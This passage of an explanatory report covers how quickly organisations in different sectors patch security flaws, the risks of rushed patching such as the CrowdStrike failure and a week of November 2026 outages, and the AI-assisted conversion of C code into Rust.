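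Operators close less urgent flaws more slowly. In 2019 the security company Kenna and the Cyentia Institute, a research firm, found that organisations of all sizes typically closed about one in ten of their open flaws each month. At that rate, an organisation would need six to seven months to halve its backlog, even if no new flaws appeared. All these figures predate the surge of AI-found flaws in 2026.

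### Is there a speed limit?

A week after counting begins, 60% to 70% of vulnerability instances are still unfixed, and that share has barely changed in four years. Verizon suggests that this may be the "speed of light" for patching, a limit on how fast organizations can do it. Qualys, which sells automated repair, goes further and argues that no extra spending on staff or tools can close the gap.

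The data show only that organisations with similar routines patch at similar speeds. The quickest operators in the Heartbleed and PHP emergencies patched within a day or two, but most organisations have less complete lists of their machines and less central control over them.

The slowest machines account for much of the delay. Spring4Shell, a 2022 flaw in a popular Java framework, took an average of 266 days to fix, while the median was only about 49 days. Qualys attributes the gap to forgotten servers, remote laptops, equipment that staff bought without telling the IT department, and machines that someone kept putting off fixing.

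Faster patching would not have stopped every attack on the 52 well-known flaws that Qualys studied. Attackers were faster than operators in 88% of cases, but they had exploited 29 of the flaws on or before the day of disclosure, when few operators could have had a fix. Among the other 23, attackers were faster in about 17 cases. Qualys chose flaws with a well-documented history of attacks, so the results may differ for less famous flaws.

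Verizon used six years of attack data to estimate how likely attackers are to return to a flaw. Once a flaw has gone 30 days without an attack, the chance of another within the next month falls to about half of what it was. It falls to about a quarter by 90 days and roughly an eighth by about nine months. Operators who can't fix everything should therefore usually start with flaws that attackers have used recently, even if the flaws are old. Verizon warns that this pattern depends on attackers having limited time to build and maintain exploits, which AI could change.

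### Browsers, phones and cloud services

Verizon reports that the share of breaches that began with an exploited flaw ranged from 42% in retail and 38% in manufacturing to 22% in finance and 20% in healthcare. It doesn't break down patching speed by industry, and the lower share in healthcare doesn't show that hospitals patch faster than factories. Attackers may get into hospitals in other ways more often. The differences in speed are easier to see in how each kind of system gets its updates.

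Updating is easiest when the software's maker controls the process. A cloud company runs the software on its own servers, so it can protect all its customers by updating them. Browser makers can send an update to every computer that has the browser and install it without asking the user.

A study of 8.4 million Windows computers, which Lbath and colleagues cite, found that a fix typically reached half of the vulnerable computers in 27 days when updates installed themselves silently, compared with 41 days when users had to act. The data end in 2012, and the comparison is between different versions of the same programs, so other improvements may explain part of the difference.

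Even software that updates silently can stay unpatched on some computers for months. In one study, patches for Google's Chrome browser reached half of the vulnerable computers in 15 days but took 246 days to reach 90%. Another study found that 97% of the copies of Chrome in use had updated within 21 days. The results differ largely because the slower figure includes computers where Chrome was installed but rarely opened. Attackers have fewer opportunities to exploit a rarely opened copy, although some can make a computer open a program its owner has forgotten.

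WinRAR, a file compression program, doesn't update automatically, so users have to notice that a new version exists and install it themselves. After a serious flaw became public in 2023, the average repair took 137 days, and Qualys found that about 15% of affected systems were still unpatched a year later.

Phones fall in between. Apple makes both the iPhone and its software, so it can update all supported models at once. Google writes Android, but most Android phones come from other companies, which have to adapt each fix to their own models. These companies eventually stop supporting those models, often while people are still using them.

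### Large companies and banks

A large bank has skilled staff and plenty of money, but it often runs old programs that it wrote or altered itself. Many of these depend on each other, so a change to one can break another. Before installing a fix, staff have to check that payments will still work and that the bank will still comply with regulations. Deloitte's *Machine speed, human decisions* describes a common routine of monthly patching with approvals that take several weeks. Deloitte recommends that companies fix a critical flaw, or formally accept the risk, within 48 hours.

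Much of the delay in patching comes from waiting for a scheduled date to install the fix. Suppose a bank allows changes to its main systems only on the first day of each month, and a fix arrives on 25 March. If testing takes ten days, the fix is ready on 4 April but can't be installed until 1 May, 37 days after it arrived. If AI cut the testing to two days, the bank could install the fix on 1 April, after seven days. But a fix that arrived on 2 April would still have to wait until May, however quickly staff tested it.

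Banks keep these schedules because a failed update could stop customers from paying their bills. But SouthState's *How to explain the Claude Mythos risk to your bank board* points out that attackers may now break in before a bank's own patching deadline. A spokesperson for ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, told S&P Global that current ways of installing patches could become "structurally inadequate".

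Some banks have already started patching faster. When US banks searched their systems with Mythos, they found hundreds or thousands of flaws of low to moderate severity. ARY News' *Anthropic's Mythos sends US banks rushing to plug cyber holes* reports that banks were fixing within days some flaws that might previously have waited weeks. They were also under pressure to replace technology nearing the end of support, and might have to take systems offline more often.

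If Bank of America's 1,000 contractors each cost $150,000 a year, which is only a guess, the total is $150 million, or a little over 1% of the roughly $13 billion the bank spends on technology each year. A bank of that size can afford this, but in a worldwide campaign many companies would compete for the same workers, which would raise the price of hiring them.

Network equipment can take longer to patch than ordinary computers, because restarting a router or switch may disconnect everything behind it. For one exploited flaw in Cisco's network software, Qualys found a median repair time of 232 days. Patching software that runs many virtual computers on one physical machine is similarly disruptive, because staff first have to stop or move everything running on it. In Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026), such software had the second-highest share of unrepaired machines,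 after tools for programmers.

### Hospitals and medical devices

Hospitals use many of their computers day and night and often have few staff to maintain them. In May 2017, the WannaCry attack disrupted about a third of National Health Service trusts in England and led to an estimated 19,000 cancelled appointments. Microsoft had released a fix 59 days earlier. The National Audit Office, which examines British public spending, found that the infected organisations were running unpatched or unsupported versions of Windows.

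Medical devices are harder to update. A scanner may contain an ordinary copy of Windows, but the hospital usually can't install Microsoft's fix until the scanner's maker has tested it, because an untested fix might affect the images or the radiation dose. Hospitals also expect to use an expensive scanner for ten years or more, so it can outlast the support for its operating system.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) says medical device makers can release most security fixes without a new approval. For ordinary equipment, the maker's own testing and its willingness to keep paying for it probably matter more than regulation, though people often blame regulators for the delay.

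Devices inside a patient's body need more caution because an update can itself cause harm. In August 2016 security researchers publicised flaws in pacemakers made by St. Jude Medical. A year later the FDA approved a fix for about 465,000 devices in the United States. Patients had to visit a clinic to get it, and experience with earlier updates suggested a 0.003% chance that a pacemaker would stop working completely. At that rate, about 14 devices could be expected to fail if every patient got the update. There were no known attacks on patients, so leaving a device unpatched could be a reasonable choice.

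### Factories, power and water

Many industrial plants run continuously, so a fix for a controller with no backup that can take over may have to wait for the next shutdown. An oil refinery may shut down completely for maintenance only once every few years, and a nuclear power station typically stops to refuel every 18 to 24 months. After changing the equipment that stops a dangerous process, engineers also have to show that the equipment still works safely.

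American rules for the main power grid give operators 35 days to assess a new fix and another 35 to install it or plan some other way to reduce the risk. An operator that chooses the plan can therefore leave the flaw in place for much longer than 70 days and still follow the rules.

Delaying a patch can be expensive. In August 2018, staff at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes many of the world's advanced computer chips, connected a new machine without first checking it for viruses. A version of WannaCry spread through the company's factories and infected Windows machines that controlled production equipment. Microsoft had released the fix 17 months earlier. TSMC estimated the loss at 2% to 3% of that quarter's sales.

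Water companies often have the same kind of equipment but not a large company's staff. The United States has about 50,000 community water systems, and roughly nine in ten serve fewer than 10,000 people. Many rely on an outside contractor to change their control systems, so even a simple update may have to wait for the contractor's next visit.

### Aircraft and cars

Regulators have to approve the software that flies an aircraft, so a manufacturer can't quickly write and release a new version. But installing an approved version can be fast. In November 2025, Airbus announced that strong solar radiation could corrupt flight-control data on about 6,000 of its A320 family aircraft. Most only needed to go back to an earlier version of the software, which took a few hours per aircraft. Three days later, fewer than 100 aircraft still needed the fix.

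This was a safety fault, but a security flaw would raise the same practical problems. Airlines know where each aircraft is, employ mechanics at many airports, and can't legally fly the affected aircraft until they have done the work. Most importantly, Airbus already had an approved version to go back to. When Boeing had to redesign flight-control software for the 737 MAX, regulators kept the aircraft grounded in the United States for 20 months, though that review also covered wiring and pilot training.

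Patches for cars are less complicated to approve but harder to deliver. In July 2015, after two researchers showed that they could control a Jeep over the internet, Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles. Owners had to install the fix from a USB stick or visit a dealer. In American recalls generally, a quarter or more of the cars are never repaired. Many newer cars can download updates, but millions of older ones will stay on the road for another decade or more.

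### Routers and other connected devices

A home router often works for years without anyone looking at its settings. If it doesn't update itself, its owner has to learn that it has a flaw, find the right file on the maker's website and install it, which most people never do. The maker earns nothing from fixing a device it sold years ago, and some makers have gone out of business.

In April 2024 a researcher published a flaw in several models of storage device made by D-Link, a Taiwanese manufacturer of network equipment, after finding about 92,000 of the devices on the internet. Attackers began exploiting the flaw within days. D-Link had stopped supporting the models and advised owners to replace them. Because it will never release a fix, the devices will remain vulnerable for as long as they stay connected.

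Such devices also endanger other people, because attackers can take over thousands of them and use them to overload websites or hide where an attack comes from. The router still works, so its owner may notice nothing and has little reason to pay for a new one.

### Small organisations

A dentist's practice or a village school may have nobody whose job is to install updates. Verizon found that organisations with fewer than 1,000 employees made up about 96% of ransomware victims of known size. Almost all organisations are small, so this doesn't mean each one is at greater risk. But small organisations are less likely to notice an attack and have less money to recover from one.

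Small organisations can protect their systems quickly if somebody makes the fix easy to apply. On 2 March 2021, Microsoft released fixes for flaws that attackers were already exploiting in Exchange, its email server. Many small organisations ran their own Exchange servers and struggled with the update. On 15 March, Microsoft published a tool that let organisations without IT staff block the known attack with one click. A week later, it said 92% of the Exchange servers on the internet were patched or protected in this way.

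The tool wasn't solely responsible, because the attacks were in the news and governments were urging everyone to act. It also came too late for many victims. In April, the FBI got a court's permission and removed hidden access that attackers had left on hundreds of American servers.

Moving to a cloud service is a more lasting solution for organisations like these because the provider installs the updates. Many organisations then depend on how quickly and carefully one provider does this.

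### Which limits could money and AI relax?

| Limit | Could more money or staff help? | Could AI help? |
|---|---|---|
| Not knowing what is installed | Yes | Yes, by searching and keeping lists |
| Testing | Yes | Yes, where a realistic test copy exists |
| Installation work | Yes | Yes, if the machine accepts remote updates |
| Waiting for a shutdown | Yes, by buying backup equipment | Very little |
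| Physical access | Partly, by sending technicians | Very little |
| Certification | Partly, if regulators hire more reviewers | It can prepare evidence, but people have to judge it |
| Lost source code | Sometimes | Possibly, by changing the finished program |
| End-of-life products | Sometimes, if the maker agrees | It can write a fix, but may have no way to install it |

Labour and testing are the easiest limits to relax, and they affect the largest number of ordinary business computers. Companies may be testing some updates more than they need to. Lbath and colleagues cite a study of automatic security updates to software projects' components. The projects accepted 65% of the updates, and only 3% of updates broke the build process. An undetected fault could still cause problems later, but the result suggests that companies could let routine updates through after automatic tests and save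 staff time for the riskier ones.

More money can also solve problems that look technical. Microsoft ended free support for Windows XP in 2014, but it still had the code and staff to write fixes, and it released one during the WannaCry attack in 2017. Some end-of-life software therefore stays unpatched because nobody has paid or persuaded the maker to fix it.

Software is harder to repair when its source code is missing, but it is sometimes possible. In 2017, Microsoft fixed a flaw in an old tool for writing equations in Office. Researchers who examined the fix concluded that Microsoft had edited the finished program directly, which suggested that it no longer had usable source code. Two months later, after people found more flaws, Microsoft removed the tool. AI could make this kind of editing easier, but testing is difficult when nobody fully understands how the program is supposed to work.

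A device's owner may be unable to install a correct fix. Many devices accept only updates that carry the maker's digital signature, which stops attackers from installing their own software. But if the maker has closed and hasn't released its signing key, the owner can't install anyone else's fix, including one written by AI, without finding a way around the device's security.

AI and money could therefore help a lot with patching in offices and banks, less in hospitals and factories, and very little on abandoned routers. If only the easier repairs speed up, attackers will probably focus more on the systems that can't be patched as quickly.

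### What can operators do without a fix?

An operator can put a filter in front of a vulnerable system, isolate it from other systems, switch off the feature that contains the flaw, or replace the system. All of these work in some circumstances, but researchers have measured their effects much less often than those of patching.

Filtering can protect systems that stay unpatched. In the Jeep case, the mobile network that connected the cars blocked the route the researchers had used, which protected even owners who never installed the update. The National Audit Office concluded that hospitals could have prevented WannaCry infections by managing their internet-facing firewalls properly, whether or not they had patched. But a filter only works if it recognises the attack or blocks its route, and Cloudflare's filter didn't always do so in the PHP emergency.

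There is little evidence that isolation protects systems that can't be patched. Lbath and colleagues found government advice recommending it, but no measurements of how well it works. Isolation also tends to break down because people connect new equipment, plug in USB sticks or open a connection for remote maintenance. TSMC's infection began when staff connected a new machine.

The evidence for building barriers inside software is better. After Google separated websites from each other inside Chrome, reports of flaws that could let one site read another's data fell from nine to two in six months. The numbers are small, and Google measured its own product. The owner of an old factory controller can't redesign it this way.

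Removing unneeded features leaves attackers with less code to attack. In one study, researchers tailored the Linux kernel to particular uses and removed 50% to 85% of the code that attackers could reach. More recently, a company used AI on OpenSSH, a remote login program, to remove a fifth of the code that strangers could reach before logging in. Neither result shows how many attacks this would prevent, since the remaining code might still contain a flaw that attackers could exploit.

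If prevention fails, an operator can still try to detect intruders before they do much damage. AI may help with this, but it isn't reliable yet. Lbath and colleagues cite one test in which an AI system missed at least 40% of the alerts that came from a real attack. They also found no study that tested any of these protections against an attacker using AI.

Of these measures, only replacement removes the flaw completely, and its cost varies widely. A household can replace a router for less than $100, while a hospital may pay more than $1 million for a new scanner. A plant may have to stop production to replace a controller, and then prove that the new one is safe. Replacing many systems at once would also require enough factory capacity to make the new equipment and enough engineers to install it, and AI cannot supply either quickly.

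## Can hurried patching do more harm than the flaws it removes?

The testing and fixed schedules that delay patches exist because updates sometimes break the systems they are meant to protect. If organisations install many more patches with less testing, they may prevent some attacks but cause more failures of their own.

### Why updates break things

Suppose the fix for the picture-preview library makes it reject any picture that breaks the rules of its format. One of the hospital's old scanners has always produced pictures that break a minor rule, and the previews worked anyway. After the update, doctors see blank boxes. The fix is correct, but the hospital relied on the library accepting these pictures, which nobody had promised it would keep doing.

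Other failures happen because a supplier can't test an update with every mix of hardware, settings and other software that its customers use. Many updates also require a restart, and a server that has run for a year may fail to start again because of an old fault unrelated to the patch.

A patch can also fail to remove the flaw completely, as about 7% did in the study that Lbath and colleagues cite. Operators who install an incomplete patch risk breaking something and then have to patch again, as they did with Log4Shell.

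It is harder to say how often patches cause trouble. *Timing the Application of Security Patches for Optimal Uptime* (Beattie, Arnold and colleagues, 2002) examined 136 CVE entries from 1999 to 2001. Vendors had issued patches for 112 of them, and later revised or withdrew 20 (18%). Half of the 20 problems came to light within about 17 days, but one took 500 days. Some revisions may have fixed faults that affected few customers, and vendors' testing has probably changed a good deal in 25 years. In the more recent study of automatic updates to software components, only 3% of updates broke the build process. Shostack, who worked on the 2002 study, points out that administrators remember bad patches and forget the ones that worked, so they may overestimate how often patches fail.

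### CrowdStrike, July 2024

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent its Windows customers a file of new rules for recognising attacks. The rules used 21 inputs, but CrowdStrike's program supplied only 20, so it tried to read memory beyond the end of the list of inputs. Because the program ran in the core of Windows, this error crashed the whole computer, and many computers crashed again every time they restarted.

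Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million machines failed, which was less than 1% of all Windows computers. The failures disrupted airlines, banks and hospitals worldwide. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but a computer that couldn't start usually couldn't download the correction. Staff had to visit many of the machines and delete the file by hand. It took about ten days to get 99% of the affected machines working again.

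The file was a security update but not a patch, because it didn't repair a vulnerability. CrowdStrike sent out such files often and quickly to keep up with attackers. It released new versions of its main program in stages, and customers could choose to stay a version behind, but neither precaution covered these files.

### Staged rollout and rollback

In a staged rollout, the supplier sends an update to a small group of machines first and watches for trouble before sending it to more. If CrowdStrike had first sent its update to 1% of the 8.5 million machines that crashed and waited an hour, only about 85,000 would have crashed. CrowdStrike has since begun releasing these files in stages and given customers more control over when they receive them.

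Rollback means returning to the earlier version. It works best when the supplier can do it remotely, the machine still starts, and the update hasn't changed stored data into a form the earlier version can't read.

Releasing a security patch in stages gives attackers time to study it before every machine has it, and rolling the patch back restores the flaw. A supplier can shorten that time by making the stages last hours instead of weeks, but then it will notice only the faults that appear quickly before the full release.

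### The outages of 12 to 17 November 2026

Seven large American organisations had serious failures within six days, and some people blamed the rush to patch flaws found by AI. *Incidents in the news* (Hochstein, 2026) collects the explanations available by 18 November. The table adds later findings.

| System | Date | Cause its owner or officials gave | Security patch involved? |
|---|---|---|---|
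| Microsoft 365 (email and office software) | 12–13 November | A hidden Windows defect that appeared under heavy load | None reported |
| US air traffic network | 13 November | A flood of connection attempts, with a new router under investigation | None reported |
| Workday (payroll and staff records) | 13 November | Services at a backup site wrote to the live databases | None reported |
| JPMorgan Chase | 16 November | A software bug in the bank's own hardware systems | Unknown |
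| United Airlines | 16 November | A system outage, with no detailed cause | Unknown |
| The NSA's classified network | 17 November | Systems failed to restart after PHP patching | Yes |
| Apple (iCloud, Apple Pay and others) | 17 November | An internal update | Unknown |

The Microsoft outage lasted almost 24 hours, according to 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026*. Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026), which replaced a preliminary version on 20 November, attributes it to a defect in the servers that direct traffic to the company's email service. Three ordinary conditions combined to expose the defect: maintenance had reduced capacity, Teams chat traffic had moved to the same servers, and North American traffic was at its peak. The report's summary does not mention a security patch.

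However, the defect did arrive in a fix, which Microsoft began installing in July (Rees, 2026, *FAA Ground Stop, Microsoft 365, Chase and NSA Outages*). The fix passed the load tests because the problem was worse on machines with more processor cores than the test machines had, and it then ran worldwide for months before the three conditions coincided. When servers failed, the system automatically sent their traffic to healthy ones, which then failed too, until more than 80% were unresponsive. Microsoft normally releases changes in stages and can roll them back, but the staged release had not revealed the defect, and such an old change was hard to reverse quickly.

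The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped departures across the country for nearly five hours. Scribner (2026) reports in *What we know about what caused the FAA's nationwide ground stop* that the agency's network was receiving 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds. The contractor L3Harris had been installing a new router at a radio site in Arkansas. The system recovered after L3Harris blocked traffic from that site and a radar site in Texas, and the FAA then switched off one function on about 60 similar routers. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy also pointed to the contractor's work on old equipment, Berger and Rose (2026) report in *FAA blames Friday's ground stop on 'equipment issue' during telecoms network upgrade*. The work was an equipment upgrade, and nobody has publicly tied it to a security flaw.

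Only the failure at the National Security Agency (NSA), America's electronic spying agency, has a confirmed link to patching. *NSA resumes normal operations following internal network disruptions* (Matishak, 2026) describes three days of disruption to the network that staff use for classified messages. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said in a television interview that some systems had not come back up as expected after PHP patching. The NSA itself mentioned only "scheduled routine maintenance".

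Clayton's account doesn't show that the patch was faulty, since restarting the systems could have exposed an older problem. It is also unclear whether the NSA hurried. The agency had recommended the PHP patches to others in October. If it installed them on its own network during the 17 November maintenance, it did so almost four weeks after their release.

### Did the rush to patch cause them?

*‘The whole internet screams at once’* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Senator Mark Warner blamed organisations racing to fix flaws that AI finds faster than companies can repair them. Bank chiefs and the NSA reportedly told members of Congress the same thing in private. *AI*, an investor's newsletter (Parekh, 2026), treats this as the hidden explanation for the week's events. These people know their own systems, so their statements deserve some weight, but nobody has published evidence for them, and a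 bank may prefer to blame an urgent national problem rather than its own mistake.

Officials mostly did not address whether rushed patches caused the failures. Clayton told Congress with "a high level of confidence" that the failures had different causes and were not cyberattacks, according to News Made Clear's *Microsoft, FAA and NSA outages raise questions over AI and reliability* (2026). That does not rule out rushed patching, because seven organisations could each have rushed a different patch. The details that have emerged about Microsoft, the FAA and Workday are stronger evidence against Warner's explanation, since none of them points to an urgent security patch.

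Chase, United and Apple have released too little detail to show whether patching was involved. Early explanations can also change. Microsoft blamed an earlier upgrade of its network capacity on 13 November, and two days later it described the July defect.

Downdetector, which collects users' complaints, received 6.4 million American reports in the week, four times the usual number. But Mark Giles of Downdetector's owner, Ookla, told Gioino that the timing looked like "a bit of a coincidence". Downdetector calls an outage large if one company draws more than 50,000 American reports in a day, which happens slightly more than once a week on average. If large outages happened independently at a rate of 1.2 a week, about 3% of weeks, or one or two a year, would have four or more, as this one did. In the previous year, two weeks had more than four.

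Longer records don't show a growing problem either. Excluding the pandemic years, outages in Downdetector's American and British data have fallen since about 2022. In a 2026 survey by the Uptime Institute, which studies data centres, 47% of 715 owners and operators had suffered an outage with noticeable effects in the previous three years. That was three percentage points lower than in 2025 and continued a six-year decline.

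These records are a poor test of the effects of AI-driven patching, though. The survey took place before November and covered the previous three years, most of which came before the surge of AI-found flaws. Downdetector's data don't show what caused an outage, so failed patches could be causing a growing share of a falling total. Downdetector also relies on complaints from the public, so it would miss outages like the one on the NSA's internal network, the only one with a confirmed link to security patching.

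The most likely explanation is that most of these failures came from changes to working systems, and that security patching was one of several kinds of change. This is an inference from incomplete accounts, but it gives a reason to worry about faster patching, because more patches mean more changes. After the outages, former security officials also warned that pressure to fix flaws quickly can increase the risk of downtime if people are not careful, according to *Recent tech outages raise concerns over how agencies, businesses maintain critical systems* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

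### When is the best day to install a patch?

An operator who installs a patch on the first day may be among the first to discover that it is faulty. By waiting, the operator lets others find the fault and gives the vendor time to correct it, but attackers have longer to strike. Beattie and colleagues turned this choice into a formula. They recommend patching on the first day *t* when:

*F*(*t*) × cost of recovering from a bad patch + cost of installing ≤ *B*(*t*) × cost of a break-in

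*F*(*t*), the chance that the patch is bad and nobody has noticed yet, falls with time, while *B*(*t*), the chance of a break-in if the operator hasn't patched, rises.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company would lose $100,000 if it installed a bad patch and $1 million if attackers broke in. The chance of installing a bad patch is 10% on the day of release and halves every five days. Once attacks begin, the company has a 0.05% chance of a break-in each day until it patches, which adds $500 a day to its expected loss. Installing the patch costs the same on any day, so that cost can be left out.

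The table gives the total expected loss, rounded to the nearest $100, in three situations.

| Day of installation | Attacks begin on day 10 | Attacks begin on day 2 | Attacks begin on day 2 and are four times as likely to succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $10,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| 2 | $7,600 | $7,600 | $7,600 |
| 5 | $5,000 | $6,500 | $11,000 |
| 7 | $3,800 | $6,300 | $13,800 |
| 10 | $2,500 | $6,500 | $18,500 |
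| 15 | $3,800 | $7,800 | $27,300 |
| Best day | Day 10 | Day 7 | Day 2 |

If attacks begin on day 10, the company should wait until then to install the patch. If they begin on day 2, the best day is still as late as day 7, because until then each day of waiting reduces the expected loss from a bad patch by more than $500. If the daily risk from attacks is also four times as high, the best day is day 2. If attacks at that higher rate began before the patch was released, the company should install it immediately. In this example, AI that helps attackers reach more victims shortens the sensible wait more than AI that only helps them start sooner.

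The 2002 formula gives a later day. If *B*(*t*) means the chance of a break-in by day *t*, the formula's two sides cross on day 14 in the first situation, when the total expected loss is about $3,400. Total risk is lowest when waiting another day adds as much attack risk as it removes patch risk, which here happens before day 14. Beattie and colleagues instead describe the crossing point as the time of lowest total risk.

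They also suggested that administrators who couldn't estimate the risk of attack install patches after either 10 or 30 days. Waiting that long would now be dangerous for flaws that attackers use within days of disclosure. But if only about 1% of flaws are ever exploited and 3% of patches cause trouble, the failures caused by rushing every patch could easily outnumber the break-ins prevented. That comparison is only rough, because a break-in often does more harm than a failed update.

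Waiting also works only if others install the patch first. Beattie and colleagues admit in a footnote that their advice would be much less effective if everyone followed it. If every company waited ten days, they would all discover a fault in the patch on day 10. A staged rollout avoids this because the supplier decides who goes first and can choose machines whose failure would do little harm.

### Many patches at once

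Installing many patches at once saves testing and restarts, which hospitals would need to do in a busy month, but it makes a failure harder to trace. Suppose a hospital installs 50 patches in one night, and each has a 2% chance of causing a failure, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. Installing them one at a time would not change that figure, but staff would know which patch to remove. After a combined update, if one patch is to blame, they can remove half of the patches, see whether the fault goes away, and repeat with the half that contains it, which takes about six rounds. If the fault appears only when two particular patches are both installed, there are 1,225 possible pairs.

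A faulty patch is more dangerous when many organisations install it at once. If one hospital's records system fails, ambulances can go to another hospital, unless that one installed the same patch that night. A backup system also fails if it received the patch along with the main one. And if technicians have to repair each machine in person, as they did for many machines after the CrowdStrike update, thousands of organisations will be competing for the same technicians.

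Mass patching would therefore be safer if organisations installed each patch at different times, and if hospitals, banks and power companies kept some backup systems on the old version until the new one had proved reliable. Those backups would remain vulnerable, so their owners would need to keep them off the internet. When attackers are already exploiting a flaw on a large scale, there may be only hours for a staged rollout. A campaign that patched every flaw that quickly would lose most of the protection that staging provides, even for the many flaws that nobody was going to attack.

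## Could the world's software be rewritten instead?

Patching removes only the flaws that somebody has found. The developers of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, faced this problem on a small scale when they searched Bun for memory errors around the clock and kept finding more. Bun's creator, Sumner (2026), writes in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that they could have gone on fixing such bugs one at a time "in perpetuity", but they moved Bun to Rust instead.

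Memory-safety flaws make up roughly 70% of reported vulnerabilities in critical systems such as Chrome and Windows, according to Dan Wallach, who runs a US government programme on the subject (Wallach (2026), in *Solving the memory safety problem, once and for all*). A patch removes one such flaw, but rewriting a program in a memory-safe language can remove nearly all of them at once, including those that only a future AI model would have found.

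### What a safer language prevents

Suppose the picture-preview library stores a row of 100 pixels and, because of a counting mistake, tries to read the 101st. C lets the program read whatever lies next in memory, which might be part of a password. Rust tracks the row's length and stops the program. Its compiler, the tool that turns source code into a working program, also rejects code that keeps using memory it has already released.

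Suppose doctors should see only their own patients' pictures, but a programmer wrote a rule that shows the pictures to any logged-in member of staff. Rust accepts this because the code is valid and only the rule is wrong. Rust also can't prevent an administrator from leaving the picture folder open to the internet. Stopping the program can itself cause trouble. Wallach mentions a November 2025 Cloudflare outage that began when a Rust program stopped because a value was missing.

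Safe Rust would probably have prevented Heartbleed and the two PHP flaws or turned them into crashes. It would probably not have prevented Log4Shell, which arose in Java code, because Java already prevents most memory errors.

Software rewritten in Rust can still have security flaws. The October 2026 release of Ubuntu, a popular version of Linux, runs Rust versions of all the basic commands for copying, moving and deleting files. Botmonster Tech's *Big Rust rewrites of 2026* (2026) reports that an audit of the new code found 113 problems, which led to 44 CVE records. Most were mistakes in how the commands handled file locations, permissions and errors, and none was a memory-safety flaw. One let the delete command bypass the safeguard that protects the whole system.

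Linux's leading developers disagree about how much Rust would help. Greg Kroah-Hartman thinks it would have caught about 80% of the kernel's past CVEs, while Linus Torvalds says it fixes "a few easy bugs" and leaves the logic errors. Both could be right if most of the kernel's flaws are easy bugs but the rest cause the most trouble.

### Android's experience

The best evidence comes from Android, where memory-safety flaws made up 76% of vulnerabilities in 2019. The number of these flaws fell from 223 that year to under 50 in 2024, according to The Tech Tribune's *Android Moves to Rust; Cuts Memory Vulnerabilities by 68%*. By 2025 they made up less than 20% of vulnerabilities (Vander Stoep, 2025, *Rust in Android*).

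The same figures suggest that other kinds of flaw became more common. In 2019, the 223 flaws were 76% of the total, which leaves about 70 others. In 2024, just under 50 were 24% of the total, which leaves about 150 others. More code or more searching may explain the increase, but changing the language didn't stop it.

Google achieved this mainly by writing new code in Rust and other safe languages, leaving most of the old C and C++ in place. This works because flaws tend to be concentrated in new code, as people gradually find and fix those in older code. If they fixed half of the remaining flaws every three years, nine-year-old code would have an eighth of its original flaws. Once developers stop adding new memory errors, the total falls even if nobody rewrites the old code.

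However, researchers measured this decline before reports of old flaws surged in 2026. Old code may therefore be less safe than Google assumed in its strategy, which strengthens the case for converting some of it.

The case for writing new code in Rust is already strong. Vander Stoep estimates that Android's Rust has 0.2 memory-safety flaws per million lines, compared with about 1,000 for its C and C++. The Rust figure rests on a single flaw in about five million lines, which Google caught before release, and people have had less time to search that code. But even if they had missed 99 out of every 100 flaws in the Rust code, its rate would still be only a fiftieth of the rate for C and C++. Rust doesn't seem to slow developers down either. Rust changes spend about 25% less time in review than C++ changes, and Google undoes larger Rust changes about a quarter as often as larger C++ ones.

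### How AI converts C to Rust

An older tool, C2Rust, converts C to Rust by fixed rules. The result works like the original, but *Heimdall* (2026) describes it as "pervasively unsafe". Rust lets programmers mark parts of a program as unsafe, which permits operations that the compiler can't check. Programmers need this to control hardware or call C code. If a converter marks nearly everything as unsafe, the old memory errors can survive the conversion.

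In June 2025 DARPA, the US military's research agency, began a programme called TRACTOR, short for Translating All C to Rust. DARPA wants the automatic translations to be as good as a skilled Rust programmer's. Wallach manages the programme's six teams, and MIT Lincoln Laboratory evaluates their work. At the start of 2026 Wallach thought it was too early to say which team was ahead.

One team, at the chipmaker Intel, describes its method in detail (Arvinte and Cornelius (2026), in *IDEAS for TRACTOR*):

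1. Ordinary software works out which parts of the C program depend on which others.
2. An AI model translates one part at a time, beginning with those that the others need. It receives the relevant Rust written so far and examples of how the C program uses that part.
3. The compiler rejects any translation that contains unsafe code or doesn't build, and the model tries again.
4. A temporary wrapper connects the new part to the remaining C, so that the mixed program can run the old program's tests.
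5. Once everything is in Rust, the tool removes the wrappers.

With good tests, this approach converted 75 of 80 small projects, each 150 to 3,000 lines long, into versions that passed every test. Intel then tried a much larger program, built on the file-history library libgit2, without using its tests. The AI turned 112,000 lines of C into Rust that compiled and contained no unsafe code. The help command worked, but others crashed immediately. The model had left some file functions as empty placeholders, which the compiler accepts. A developer using AI then spent eight hours and $6.50 getting the official benchmark to run and one important command to produce exactly the right output.

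Wang, Paulsen and colleagues (2026) had better results with mid-sized programs. They converted six interpreters (programs that run other programs), each 6,000 to 23,000 lines long. All six passed their tests after one to 11 brief human interventions.

### How good are the tests?

Developers usually check a translation by running the old and new programs on the same inputs and comparing the results. This can miss differences that appear only on inputs nobody tried. Hassnain (2026), in *Re-Testing LLM-Based C-to-Rust Translations Against Their Original C*, retested published translations from 11 AI systems and found faulty ones from every system. Of the 160 defects found, 93 caused wrong results or crashes on ordinary inputs.

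One C function calculated *n*(2*n* − 1), which is 15 when *n* is 3, but the Rust version calculated *n*² and returned 9. Another program printed the last three lines of a file when it should have printed the last three bytes.

The systems' own checks had accepted 86 faulty translations. In 81 of these cases, the published check had never compared the programs on an input that showed the fault. Hassnain's tests caught between 20% and 91% of deliberately planted bugs, depending on the system, so there are probably more defects than the tests found. At least one of the systems used GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Newer models probably make fewer mistakes, but a weak check would miss those just as easily.

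### The largest AI-led rewrites

| Project | What AI converted | Time | Reported AI cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bun | 535,496 lines of Zig | 11 days | About $165,000 | Stable release in August 2026, 19 known new bugs, all fixed |
| GitHub's Copilot runtime | TypeScript, into over 800,000 lines of Rust | About 14.5 weeks | $120,000 in headlines | Finished |
| Part of the Ladybird browser | C++, into about 25,000 lines of Rust | About two weeks | Not given | Identical output, no new bugs known in February 2026 |
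| libgit2 example | 112,000 lines of C | Not given | About $2,500 | An experiment that needed repair |

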